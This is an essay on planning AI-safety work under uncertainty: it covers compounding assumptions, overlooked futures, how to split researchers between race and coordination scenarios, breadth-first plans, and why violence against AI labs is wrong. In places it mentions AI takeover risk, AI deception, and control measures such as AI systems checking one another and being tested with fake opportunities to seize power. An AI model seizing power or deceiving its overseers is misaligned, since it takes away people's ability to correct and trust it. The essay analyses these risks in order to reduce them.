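Suppose the engineer has joined the safety team of a company racing to build advanced AI. The managers ignore the team, but she assumes they will listen when it matters. Her method works only on small models, but she assumes it will work on large ones. A rival is two months behind, and she assumes it will wait. The company's security is poor, but she assumes nobody will steal the model. The managers want AI to take over the safety research, and she assumes this AI will be honest. If each assumption has an independent 30% chance of being true, there is only about a 0.24% chance that she is in the world she is planning for.

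The table shows what happens as she adds assumptions. In it, her work raises the chance of survival by 50 percentage points if all her assumptions are true, which is very generous. The last column shows how low the chance of survival would have to be if any of her assumptions is false for the plan to be certain to do more good than harm.

| Assumptions at 30% each | Chance that all are true | Gain in total survival | Survival elsewhere must be below |
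|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 15 points | 21% |
| 2 | 9% | 4.5 points | 4.9% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 1.4 points | 1.4% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 0.4 points | 0.4% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 0.12 points | 0.12% |

This helps explain Yudkowsky's remark that if expected utility ever justified staking everything on an improbable assumption, "you'd get to make exactly one of them, ever." Someone who puts the chance of survival elsewhere at 10% could make one such assumption without worrying about side effects, but not two. With five assumptions, even someone who puts that chance at only 0.2% would have to worry.

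"Exactly one" can't be a precise rule, though. Two independent assumptions that are each 90% likely have an 81% chance of both being true, so planning around them is much safer than planning around one assumption at 30%. Assumptions can also be related. If the engineer's first assumption has a 30% chance, and each of the other four has an 80% chance once the earlier ones are true, the chance of all five is about 12%. One of Ladish's readers remembered Yudkowsky saying that you can do this "approximately once", which seems closer to the truth. The serious mistake is to lose count of the assumptions, and Yudkowsky says most people who reason this way never start counting.

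### Futures nobody has listed

Suppose a planner avoids both mistakes by making only one assumption and choosing a plan that does no harm if it is false. She could still be wrong that humanity is lost unless that assumption is true.

Raemon has watched people make this mistake in *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game whose players normally experiment as they go. He asked three junior alignment researchers to write a complete plan for a level before making a move, and to estimate how likely each step was to work. Each of them decided that the level was impossible unless some doubtful guess about the rules was true, and then gave that guess a probability of about 70%. When the guess turned out to be false, they made another on the same grounds, and then a third. All nine guesses were wrong, though one researcher had lowered his estimate to 60%. If those percentages had been accurate and the guesses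 independent, the chance of all nine being wrong would have been less than 1 in 30,000.

The levels did have solutions. Each time a player said a level was impossible unless the guess was true, the player had overlooked the real solution.

They even had a better excuse than people working on AI. If you know that a puzzle has a solution and have ruled out every guess but one, that guess is probably right. Nobody has promised that alignment has a solution. As Paul Christiano argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), researchers chose the problem because it was important, and nobody is making sure that the game is fair.

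This was an informal test with three people and a game that is often deliberately misleading. A later group, which included more experienced and more pessimistic people, seemed to do better. One solved the level on the first try, and another failed but had given a suitably low estimate of success. A third gave about 50% each time and expected surprises, but was still shaken by how strange the mistakes were.

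Yudkowsky makes the bolder claim that people overlook most of the futures in which humanity survives. He says that in those futures, people keep an accurate picture of a terrible situation and improve their chances where they can, rather than winning a bet on a clever scheme. Then something unexpectedly makes the problem easier, and they have the resources and good sense to take advantage of it.

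He gives two reasons. The miracle a particular planner hopes for is much less likely than the occurrence of some miracle. And people who have convinced themselves that the bad news is false will struggle to notice a real opportunity or persuade anyone else to act on it. Both reasons are plausible, but they don't establish what most futures in which humanity survives look like.

Suppose there is a 4% chance of some unforeseen breakthrough and a 1% chance that one particular scheme works. If a clear-sighted field could use half of all breakthroughs, staying clear-sighted would be worth 2 percentage points, twice as much as the scheme. If it could use only one in ten, staying clear-sighted would be worth 0.4 points, less than the scheme. In another exchange, Yudkowsky said a miracle had less than a 10% chance of saving humanity. He blamed much of this on how unprepared people seemed to be, not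 on a shortage of miracles. So preparation could help a lot, but his answer doesn't show that it would.

In *Success without dignity*, Karnofsky imagines quite different survivors, who do many silly things, ignore many good ideas and get lucky. Nobody can inspect the surviving worlds to see who is right. Yudkowsky's description follows fairly naturally from his belief that no existing plan will work, but people who don't share that belief have little reason to accept the description.

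Christiano, who disagrees with Yudkowsky about a great deal, has a better argument for much the same advice, and it doesn't require knowing what the surviving worlds look like. He says that even if alignment turns out to be easy, a person who bet on that will probably have guessed wrong about what makes it easy. Suppose there is a 20% chance that alignment is easy, and ten equally likely ways it could be. Someone who plans around one of them is betting on a 2% chance. Christiano thinks people who expect doom should instead try to improve the log-odds of success generally, so that they can use whichever lucky break arrives.

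### Planning, believing and building one part

A person can plan on an assumption without believing it. Christiano's research concentrates on cases where almost everything goes against the researchers, although he thinks a good deal of humanity's chance of survival comes from easier worlds. Choosing to work on the hard cases hasn't changed how likely he thinks they are.

Raemon's players, by contrast, said aloud that they wouldn't normally think a guess likely, then called it 70% likely because they needed it to be true. A planner can check herself for this by asking whether she would bet on the assumption, or what she expects to see next year if it's false. If the engineer tells her employer that inspections have a 10% chance of happening, but turns down every other job because she is sure they will happen, she has begun to believe the assumption she was only supposed to plan around.

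High stakes make this harder to notice. One of Yudkowsky's readers imagined someone who decides when young to build a time machine, because nothing could be more valuable. Every year there is more evidence that it won't work, but the stakes make giving up seem unthinkable. If they had admitted the project was impossible, they might have invented a flying car instead.

Working on one necessary part of a larger plan, as Ladish recommends, is a different case, and the arithmetic mostly supports his advice. Suppose a plan needs five independent parts, each with a 30% chance of being ready in time. A year of work that raises one part's chance to 40% raises the whole plan's chance of working from 0.24% to 0.32%, a gain of about 0.08 points. If the engineer assumed that the other four parts would be ready, she would count a gain of 10 points, which is over a hundred times too high. A gain of 0.08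 points may still be worth a year of work, but that is the figure to compare with other projects.

### When hopeless worlds set the strategy

Some people make the opposite mistake and base their actions on the worlds they think are lost. They are nearly certain of doom, so they conclude that they might as well do something drastic, or nothing at all.

The rule about worlds that cancel out shows why this is wrong. If 99% of worlds are lost whatever anyone does, only the other 1% can give a reason to prefer a drastic act to a careful one. Suppose the chance of survival in that 1% is 50%, and a violent attack by someone worried about AI would cut it to 25% by discrediting everyone else who was worried. The attack would lower humanity's overall chance of survival by 0.25 percentage points and gain nothing. It would also hurt people in all the worlds, including the doomed ones, where they might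 still have had years to live.

According to a criminal complaint described in Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, a 20-year-old man threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of OpenAI's chief executive in April 2026, then drove to the company's headquarters and threatened to kill everyone inside. Whatever his motive, some opponents of AI regulation say that anyone who really expected AI to kill everyone would have to support violence.

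Yudkowsky answers them in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He asks how sure you would have to be that your child had terminal cancer before you started killing puppies, and says it doesn't matter, because killing puppies doesn't cure cancer. He argues that attacking one company wouldn't stop superintelligence either, since other companies would buy the chips it no longer needed and another researcher would make the next discovery a few months later. He adds that movements that turn to violence lose the sympathy of the public and of politicians, and usually fail.

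He overstates one part of this when he writes that shutting down 5% of AI research would leave everyone just as dead, only slightly later. In the 2021 discussion he said it was still better for the world to end a year later than immediately, because "Maybe the horse will sing." (In the fable, a condemned man gains a year by promising to teach the king's horse to sing.) If delay has some value, an attack that caused one wouldn't be completely useless. The stronger objections are that it would harm its victims and damage any chance of an agreement.

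Yudkowsky now wants that agreement. Under his organisation's draft treaty, governments would gather the most advanced chips into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. If a country built a secret data centre and diplomacy failed, the others should be willing to destroy it with conventional weapons. He admits that this is force too, but says a country could predict it and avoid it by obeying the treaty. He would accept the risk even if the country were North Korea, which has nuclear weapons, though he doesn't expect it to use them. He is willing to take that risk largely because he is so sure of doom. Someone who thought, like Greenblatt, that humanity had a 55% chance of avoiding a takeover even in a full race would find the risk much harder to justify.

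Despair is a less obvious form of the same mistake, and it can change the odds. In a preface to the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky relays the researcher Andrew Critch's warning that people who think coordination is impossible won't try to coordinate. He adds that some leaders at DeepMind and Anthropic would probably rather coordinate than destroy the world. The engineer's pessimism about governments won't have much effect on them, but if both companies in a two-company race assumed that the other would never slow down, neither would propose a slowdown.

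Pessimism can be convenient as well. Karnofsky says that people who think only a miracle can save us often conclude that almost nothing matters except buying time and finding brilliant people with brilliant ideas. He suspects that this conclusion suits people who would rather do pure research than deal with regulators, publicity and office politics. He says he doesn't normally like making such accusations, and a pessimist could just as easily accuse him of finding hope convenient. Neither accusation helps us estimate the odds, but each is a good reason to examine an assumption more carefully if it favors the work you enjoy.

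### What stated assumptions are good for

Specialists have to make assumptions. An engineer can't design an inspection device without assuming which chips it will inspect, who will install it and how hard the owner will try to cheat. If she tried to design for every possibility, she would probably never finish.

Assumptions do much less damage when writers state them openly. Karnofsky stated his in 2023, so readers can now check them against events. The growth of the field has helped his case, and the heavier use of reinforcement learning has hurt it. If he had said only that things would probably be fine, nobody could have told which part of his reasoning needed to change.

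Writing assumptions down also makes it easier to avoid the mistakes described above. A planner with a list can multiply the assumptions' probabilities, and her critics can ask what happens to the plan if one of them is false. The list won't include futures that nobody has thought of, though an outsider may notice one. Raemon is more hopeful about researchers who list their basic assumptions, ask what they would do if those were wrong, and learn from mentors with different views. This is his best guess, and he admits he can't yet point to results that clearly show his own training methods help.

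The engineer could write that she expects the American and Chinese governments to want inspections by 2029, and that she will look for other work if neither has paid for a trial by mid-2028. She would still be planning on an unlikely event, but the assumption would have an end date.

She can also choose assumptions that make her job harder. A device that works when the owner is determined to cheat will also work when the owner is honest, but the reverse isn't true. Christiano's research has the same advantage, because a method that works when almost everything goes wrong should usually work in easier worlds too. The drawback is that the work can take longer. If she spends four years building a cheat-proof device when a simpler one would take a year, the governments might reach a deal in the second year and have nothing to install.

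## How to divide effort between worlds

Two engineers could avoid that problem if one had a simple device ready within a year while the other spent four years on the cheat-proof version. One person usually has to choose a single future to prepare for, but people who work on AI safety don't all have to choose the same one.

A group does best by spreading out across worlds until one more person would add the same amount to humanity's chance of survival in each. Effort could add most in the world with the most savable probability, but the first people to work on a problem usually take the most promising projects, leaving less promising ones for those who join later. Eventually the next person would do more good in a less important world that few people have prepared for.

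### The 60 to 40 split

Suppose there is a 60% chance of a race and a 40% chance of coordination, and 1,000 people to divide between them. In either world, each doubling of the number of people preparing for it raises the chance of survival there by 4 percentage points, so each recruit adds less than the one before. (As before, figures without a named source are invented.)

If *n* people are preparing for the race, one more adds an amount proportional to 0.6/*n*. If *m* people are preparing for coordination, one more adds an amount proportional to 0.4/*m*. These amounts are equal when *n* and *m* are in the ratio 60 to 40, so the best split is 600 people preparing for the race and 400 for coordination.

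The table shows what happens with other splits. Gains and losses are in percentage points of the total chance of survival.

| People preparing for a race / for coordination | Gain from one more person on the race | Gain from one more on coordination | Loss compared with the best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 / 400 | 0.0058 | 0.0058 | 0 |
| 500 / 500 | 0.0069 | 0.0046 | 0.12 |
| 800 / 200 | 0.0043 | 0.0115 | 0.60 |
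| 900 / 100 | 0.0038 | 0.0231 | 1.80 |

An even split costs very little, so the group doesn't need precise probabilities. Neglecting one world almost completely costs much more.

The best split also depends on how much doubling the effort achieves in each world. If each doubling added 8 points in the coordinated world and still added 4 in the race, about 57% of the people should prepare for coordination, even though the race is more likely. Work that makes coordination more likely would need its own share.

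### What one person should do

When the split is 800 to 200, a newcomer adds 2.7 times as much by preparing for coordination. Those who join after her also add more by doing so, until 333 newcomers have brought the ratio back to 60 to 40. Each can spend all her time on one world and still improve the group's overall split.

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, recommends the same approach to uncertainty about when powerful AI will arrive. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he says that governments and the safety community should make sure somebody is preparing for each plausible date, but that individuals don't need to prepare for all of them. He thinks it is a mistake to treat one date as certain and let everyone else make the same bet.

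Skill can matter more than a shortage of people elsewhere. Someone who is three times as good at preparing for a race should stay with that work, even when the split is 800 to 200. Holden Karnofsky thinks that for most people personal fit is a reasonable way to choose between the measures he favours. Choosing by fit also makes people less likely to all move into the same understaffed area at once.

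A newcomer should also count people who haven't started yet. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that the value of extra work depends on all the work a problem will receive before someone needs the answer. He compared AI that arrives within 20 years with AI that arrives in 20 to 70 years. Going by the median guesses of researchers at his institute, the early scenario was 0.22 times as likely as the later one, but the later one would receive ten times as much work. They also thought current work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early scenario as to the later one. Multiplying these figures gives 3.3, so extra work on the early scenario would do about three times as much good.

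Cotton-Barratt's other model, in which work done now attracts more work later, favoured the later scenario by about half. Individual guesses varied so much that swapping one person's for another's could reverse the answer. He concluded that neither scenario was several orders of magnitude more valuable than the other, so people should keep both in mind.

### When everyone should work on the same thing

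Dividing effort between worlds is a mistake if small efforts achieve nothing. Suppose a working inspection system needs 50 engineers, a safety system for a company racing to build AI also needs 50, and only 60 engineers are available. Splitting them 36 to 24 would produce neither system. They should all work on one until more people arrive.

Concentrating on one world can also be right if the work is useful in another. A commenter on Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) thinks most people should prepare for AI arriving soon. He gives a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years, and 50% within five. He also expects this preparation to remain useful if AI comes later, while work aimed at a late arrival seems to help less if AI comes early.

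In the 60 to 40 example, the best split becomes 75 to 25 if a year of preparing for the race also counts as a fifth of a year of preparing for coordination, and nothing carries over the other way. If that year counts as two-fifths or more, everyone should prepare for the race.

So the commenter could be right even if his dates are only slightly more likely than later ones. But some projects wouldn't transfer well to other scenarios. Research on monitoring AI agents would probably be useful under a treaty too, but it wouldn't produce a device for inspecting foreign chips. In *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?*, MacAskill and Taylor agree that researchers who prepare for an early arrival could later move to other problems, but add that putting off all the work for later scenarios would have drawbacks.

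### Plans for one world and plans for several

Many plans assume a particular amount of political will. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, allows ten years for safety work under strong international cooperation, one to three years if the American government secures a lead, and two to nine months if a leading company has to rely on its own lead. A researcher with only two months needs methods that already work, rather than the deep understanding of AI systems that one could attempt in ten years.

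The AI Futures Project followed its scenario with a list of research ideas, *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, and noted that many of them are relevant only in a world like Plan A. Those ideas are fine for a few specialists to work on, but they would be a poor agenda for a whole field if such a world is as unlikely as the project thinks.

A plan designed for one world can also do harm in another. Plan A, for example, might do harm if the deal failed after chips had accumulated. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* estimates that computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040.

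The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, looked for policies that would be useful in any future. CFG's *AI Preparedness* describes five futures, from a plateau in AI progress to AI that automates its own development. CFG started with more than forty policies and kept the twenty that did well in all five. These include hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay and using AI to defend critical infrastructure against hackers.

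A policy that helps in only some worlds can be better than one that helps in all of them. A project that adds 2 units in every world is better than one that adds 3 units only in a world with a 60% chance, which averages 1.8 units. But it is worse than a project that adds 4 units only in that world, which averages 2.4.

CFG also warns that its policies depend on one another and that carrying out only some of them "doesn't deliver partial results". For example, a shared European laboratory would need the computing power that another policy provides. So a set of policies that suits all five futures can still fail if a government leaves one out. The warning seems too strong for the whole list, though, since better cyber defence would be useful even if Europe never built the laboratory.

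### Breadth-first plans and playbooks

Michael Dickens argues for planning around this kind of failure in *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*. His main example is Google's April 2025 plan, which he considered the best published by a leading AI company. The plan depends on eight conditions. Among them, AI must improve without sudden leaps, Google's tests must reveal dangerous abilities, and Google must devote enough computing power to alignment even when it could make more money by using that power elsewhere. If each condition were 90% likely and independent of the others, all eight would hold only 43% of the time.

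In the breadth-first plan he proposes, action X depends on condition A, action Y depends on condition B but not A, and action Z depends on neither. If each action has an independent 50% chance of working and any one is enough, the plan succeeds 87.5% of the time. A weakness shared by all three makes the plan less reliable than this suggests. If there is also a 20% chance of a sudden leap in AI's abilities that would defeat all three, the plan succeeds only 70% of the time.

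Dickens wants planners to find the route whose conditions are most likely to all hold, and he acknowledges that counting the conditions is only a rough way to do that. For example, a route that needs one condition with a 20% chance is worse than a route that needs eight with a 90% chance each.

Pursuing more methods also leaves fewer researchers on each. Suppose 30 researchers working on one method would have a 60% chance of success. Dividing them equally among three independent methods is better only if each team of ten has more than about a 26% chance. Otherwise, all 30 should work on one method and accept the risk that it fails.

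But some extra measures take very few people. One of Dickens's readers suggests paying writers for stories about well-behaved AI, in the hope that AI systems trained on the stories will behave similarly. The reader doubts this would have a large effect, but it wouldn't interfere with any other strategy.

Karnofsky prefers to think of a playbook. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, he says that a plan suits a situation where you will almost certainly fail unless you achieve several things, such as starting a company. A playbook is a set of measures that each improve the odds, so people can try several and do more of whatever works. He lists four:

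- Alignment research could produce a method that makes AI safe, or a demonstration of deception that persuades people to be careful.
- Safety standards could make companies more cautious even if they were voluntary and easy to get around.
- A careful AI company could show others good practice, or use a lead of several months for safety research.
- Better security could mean that thieves need months to steal a powerful AI system.

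He thinks a little success with any of the four would help a little, even if people badly neglected the others. For each except security, he also describes a success big enough to put humanity in a very good position on its own. He considers the AI company the riskiest because it could do enormous harm, and he discloses that his wife is president of Anthropic.

A playbook's usefulness depends on the default chance of survival. Suppose each measure multiplies the odds of survival by 1.5. Starting from 40%, one measure raises the chance to 50% and all four raise it to 77%. Starting from 1%, one measure raises it to 1.5% and all four raise it to only 4.9%. Karnofsky recognises that people who think the default chance is very low want something more like a plan. They still have reason to want a broad plan, since a narrow one could fail if one of its assumptions is false.

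### When safety is someone else's job

Specialists can each do sensible work and still leave the total risk dangerously high. If three teams each cut one of three independent risks to 5%, the chance that at least one occurs would still be about 14%.

Buck Shlegeris noticed a similar problem in his own thinking. In a 2023 talk, *The current alignment plan, and how we might improve it*, he described what a company might do if it believed it had to use very powerful AI before a less careful rival did. For example, it could have AI systems check one another's work and see how they respond to fake opportunities to seize power. He said his job was to make one period of a year or two go well, and that problems outside it were somebody else's.

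In a note published with the transcript, he estimated a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover if companies followed this kind of plan within ten years. He called that risk "totally unacceptable" and regretted having sounded so relaxed about it. The figure had come to feel low because his estimate used to be much higher and he often argued with people who were more pessimistic. He had also seen his job as helping developers make the best of whatever situation they were in, and considered avoiding bad situations "someone else's job".

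Shlegeris then suggested that people might aim for enough coordination to bring the risk down to about 1%, partly by spreading the automation of research over a decade instead of a year. Someone who compared only technical projects would have missed this option. But coordination may be much harder to achieve than a better safety test, so this doesn't show that Shlegeris should have worked on coordination instead. He still thought it was worth making sure that companies did at least as well as his plan, because he expected them to do something even riskier.

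Someone still has to add up the remaining risks. Ord would like funders, career advisers and movement builders to consider the whole range of work. Dickens wants governments to make AI companies plan for every scenario on a list, including different speeds of AI progress. Either approach could reveal a gap that no specialist was responsible for.

### What has to start early

The group also has to decide what to do now and what to leave until it knows which world has arrived. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) considers reasons to work early and reasons to wait. People see more clearly what a problem needs as it gets closer, which favours waiting. But it is easier to change a field's direction early, and training and recruitment take years to produce results. Some research also has to happen in a fixed order, so adding people later won't speed it up much.

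Verification is an example of work that takes time. Ord describes how the United States and the Soviet Union looked for a way to prove they were destroying bombers, until someone thought of sawing the aircraft in half and leaving the pieces where the other side's spy planes could see them. He thinks people find such ideas only after working on a problem for a long time, and complains that many who call AI verification impossible have thought about it for less than a day.

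Waiting can save a lot of effort, though. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a treaty, and a year of preparing for it is worth the same on average as the engineer's best alternative. If she waits to see whether the treaty happens, she has only a 10% chance of needing to spend that year preparing. Waiting is then better unless the delay would destroy more than 90% of the work's value. If preparing is worth twice as much on average as her best alternative, starting now is better if the delay would destroy more than 45% of the work's value.

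Inspection devices probably pass this test, because developing them could take longer than the last stage of a race, and they would be worthless once the race ended. A detailed rulebook for inspectors could more easily wait, because lawyers could write much of it during the negotiations, when they would know what the two governments wanted.

Slow projects can also be worth doing despite the risk that transformative AI arrives first. Ord sees about a 1 in 5 chance of it arriving within five years, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after accounting for this risk.

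### When to change direction

Some events should move people and money from one world to another:

- If a government pays for a trial of inspection hardware, or the United States and China exchange lists of their advanced chips, more engineers should prepare for coordination.
- If talks between the two countries lapse and automated research speeds up, more people should work on precautions that a careless company would accept.
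- If researchers build an AI with a known fault and no test can detect it, alignment is probably harder than they hoped, and some technical researchers should help make the case for a slowdown.
- If a government takes over the leading AI project, people who had planned to advise companies should try to work with officials.

Some signs of coordination are much stronger evidence than others. Suppose the chance of coordination is 10%, and governments would pay for a trial in half of the worlds that end in coordination but in only 5% of the rest. Seeing a trial would then raise the estimated chance of coordination to about 53%. Talks are weaker evidence because governments might hold them anyway. If governments would hold talks in 90% of the worlds that end in coordination and 60% of the rest, seeing talks would raise the estimate from 10% to only about 14%.

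An accident is harder to interpret. CFG imagines a serious accident leading to negotiations, safety standards and perhaps a pause, but also describes how that cooperation could break down while companies or governments carried on in secret. Governments' actions in the following months would be better evidence than the accident itself.

Small changes in the odds don't justify moving many people. If the chances in the original example shifted from 60:40 to 50:50, leaving everyone where they were would lose only about 0.12 percentage points. With a shift to 20:80, it would lose about 1.9 points, and hundreds of people should switch. After a small change, new recruits can restore the balance without anyone abandoning a half-finished project.
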